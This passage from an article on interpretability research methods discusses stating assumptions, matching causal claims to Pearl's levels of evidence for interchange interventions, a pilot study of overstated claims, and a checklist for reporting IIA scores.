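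A smaller audit of ten papers did include the main text, though only one person classified them. Again, none had a section dedicated to assumptions, but six discussed some of theirs. The results suggest that researchers seldom list their assumptions in one place, even when they discuss them. Lin and Liu accept that a compulsory section could become boilerplate, so they want researchers to test at least one assumption, or state what result would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

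### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels, from lowest to highest: correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. The table applies this scheme to the variable for the repeated name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

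| Level | Evidence | What one can claim | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | A probe predicts the repeated name from a site | The repeated name can be decoded here | The model uses this site to choose its answer |
| Interventional | Swaps at the site change the output as predicted on a set of test pairs | Changing this site has the predicted effect on sentences like these | This is the only place that matters, or the result holds for every kind of sentence |
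| Counterfactual | An analysis of this one sentence that also justifies what stays fixed | If the site had carried "Mary" in this sentence, the model would have written "John" | The same is true of other sentences |

Interchange interventions are hard to classify as either interventional or counterfactual evidence. Each swap tests what the model would have written for one particular input if part of its state had been different, which sounds counterfactual. But Joshi and colleagues class them as interventional, because IIA is an average over many pairs and there is no justification in the method for what is held fixed in each case. However, the checklist at the end of their paper lists interchange interventions as an example of counterfactual evidence.

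The boundary is probably less important for neural networks than for people. A doctor can't treat the same patient again under identical conditions, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, change one activation and see exactly what happens. The rerun shows what the network does with different activations. The interpretation is uncertain because the researcher has to assume that those activations carry the repeated name in order to say what the network would have done with a different one.

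In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. Typical examples were saying that a model "encodes" something after training a probe, or writing "the circuit" when other circuits might work equally well. A language model made the original classifications, with some human checking. When seven models repeated the task under identical conditions, the share of claims flagged ranged from 34% to 66%, so "about half" is only a rough estimate.

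Researchers use the same words differently, which is part of the difficulty. Even within this study, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim in the instructions to the annotators but a correlational one in the checklist. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by describing the result directly, as in "Swapping these directions changed the answer as predicted in 90% of 1,000 new pairs."

### What to publish with a score

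Researchers who report an IIA should state:

- **The hypothesis:** the algorithm, the definition of each variable, and the rival algorithms they tested.
- **The inputs:** where they came from, which ones the researchers excluded, and whether the test inputs differ from those used in the search.
- **The interventions:** the site, the permitted alignment maps, and how they chose the source inputs.
- **The difficulty of the test:** how often the algorithm predicted a changed output, how often its rivals predicted a different one, and what a site with no effect would score.
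- **The uncertainty:** the number of independent trials, the margin of error, when they decided to stop, and how many sites and settings they tried.
- **The failures:** which kinds of input the failed swaps have in common.
- **The assumptions:** what has to be true for the score to support the conclusion, together with the results of any random-network controls and checks for artefacts.
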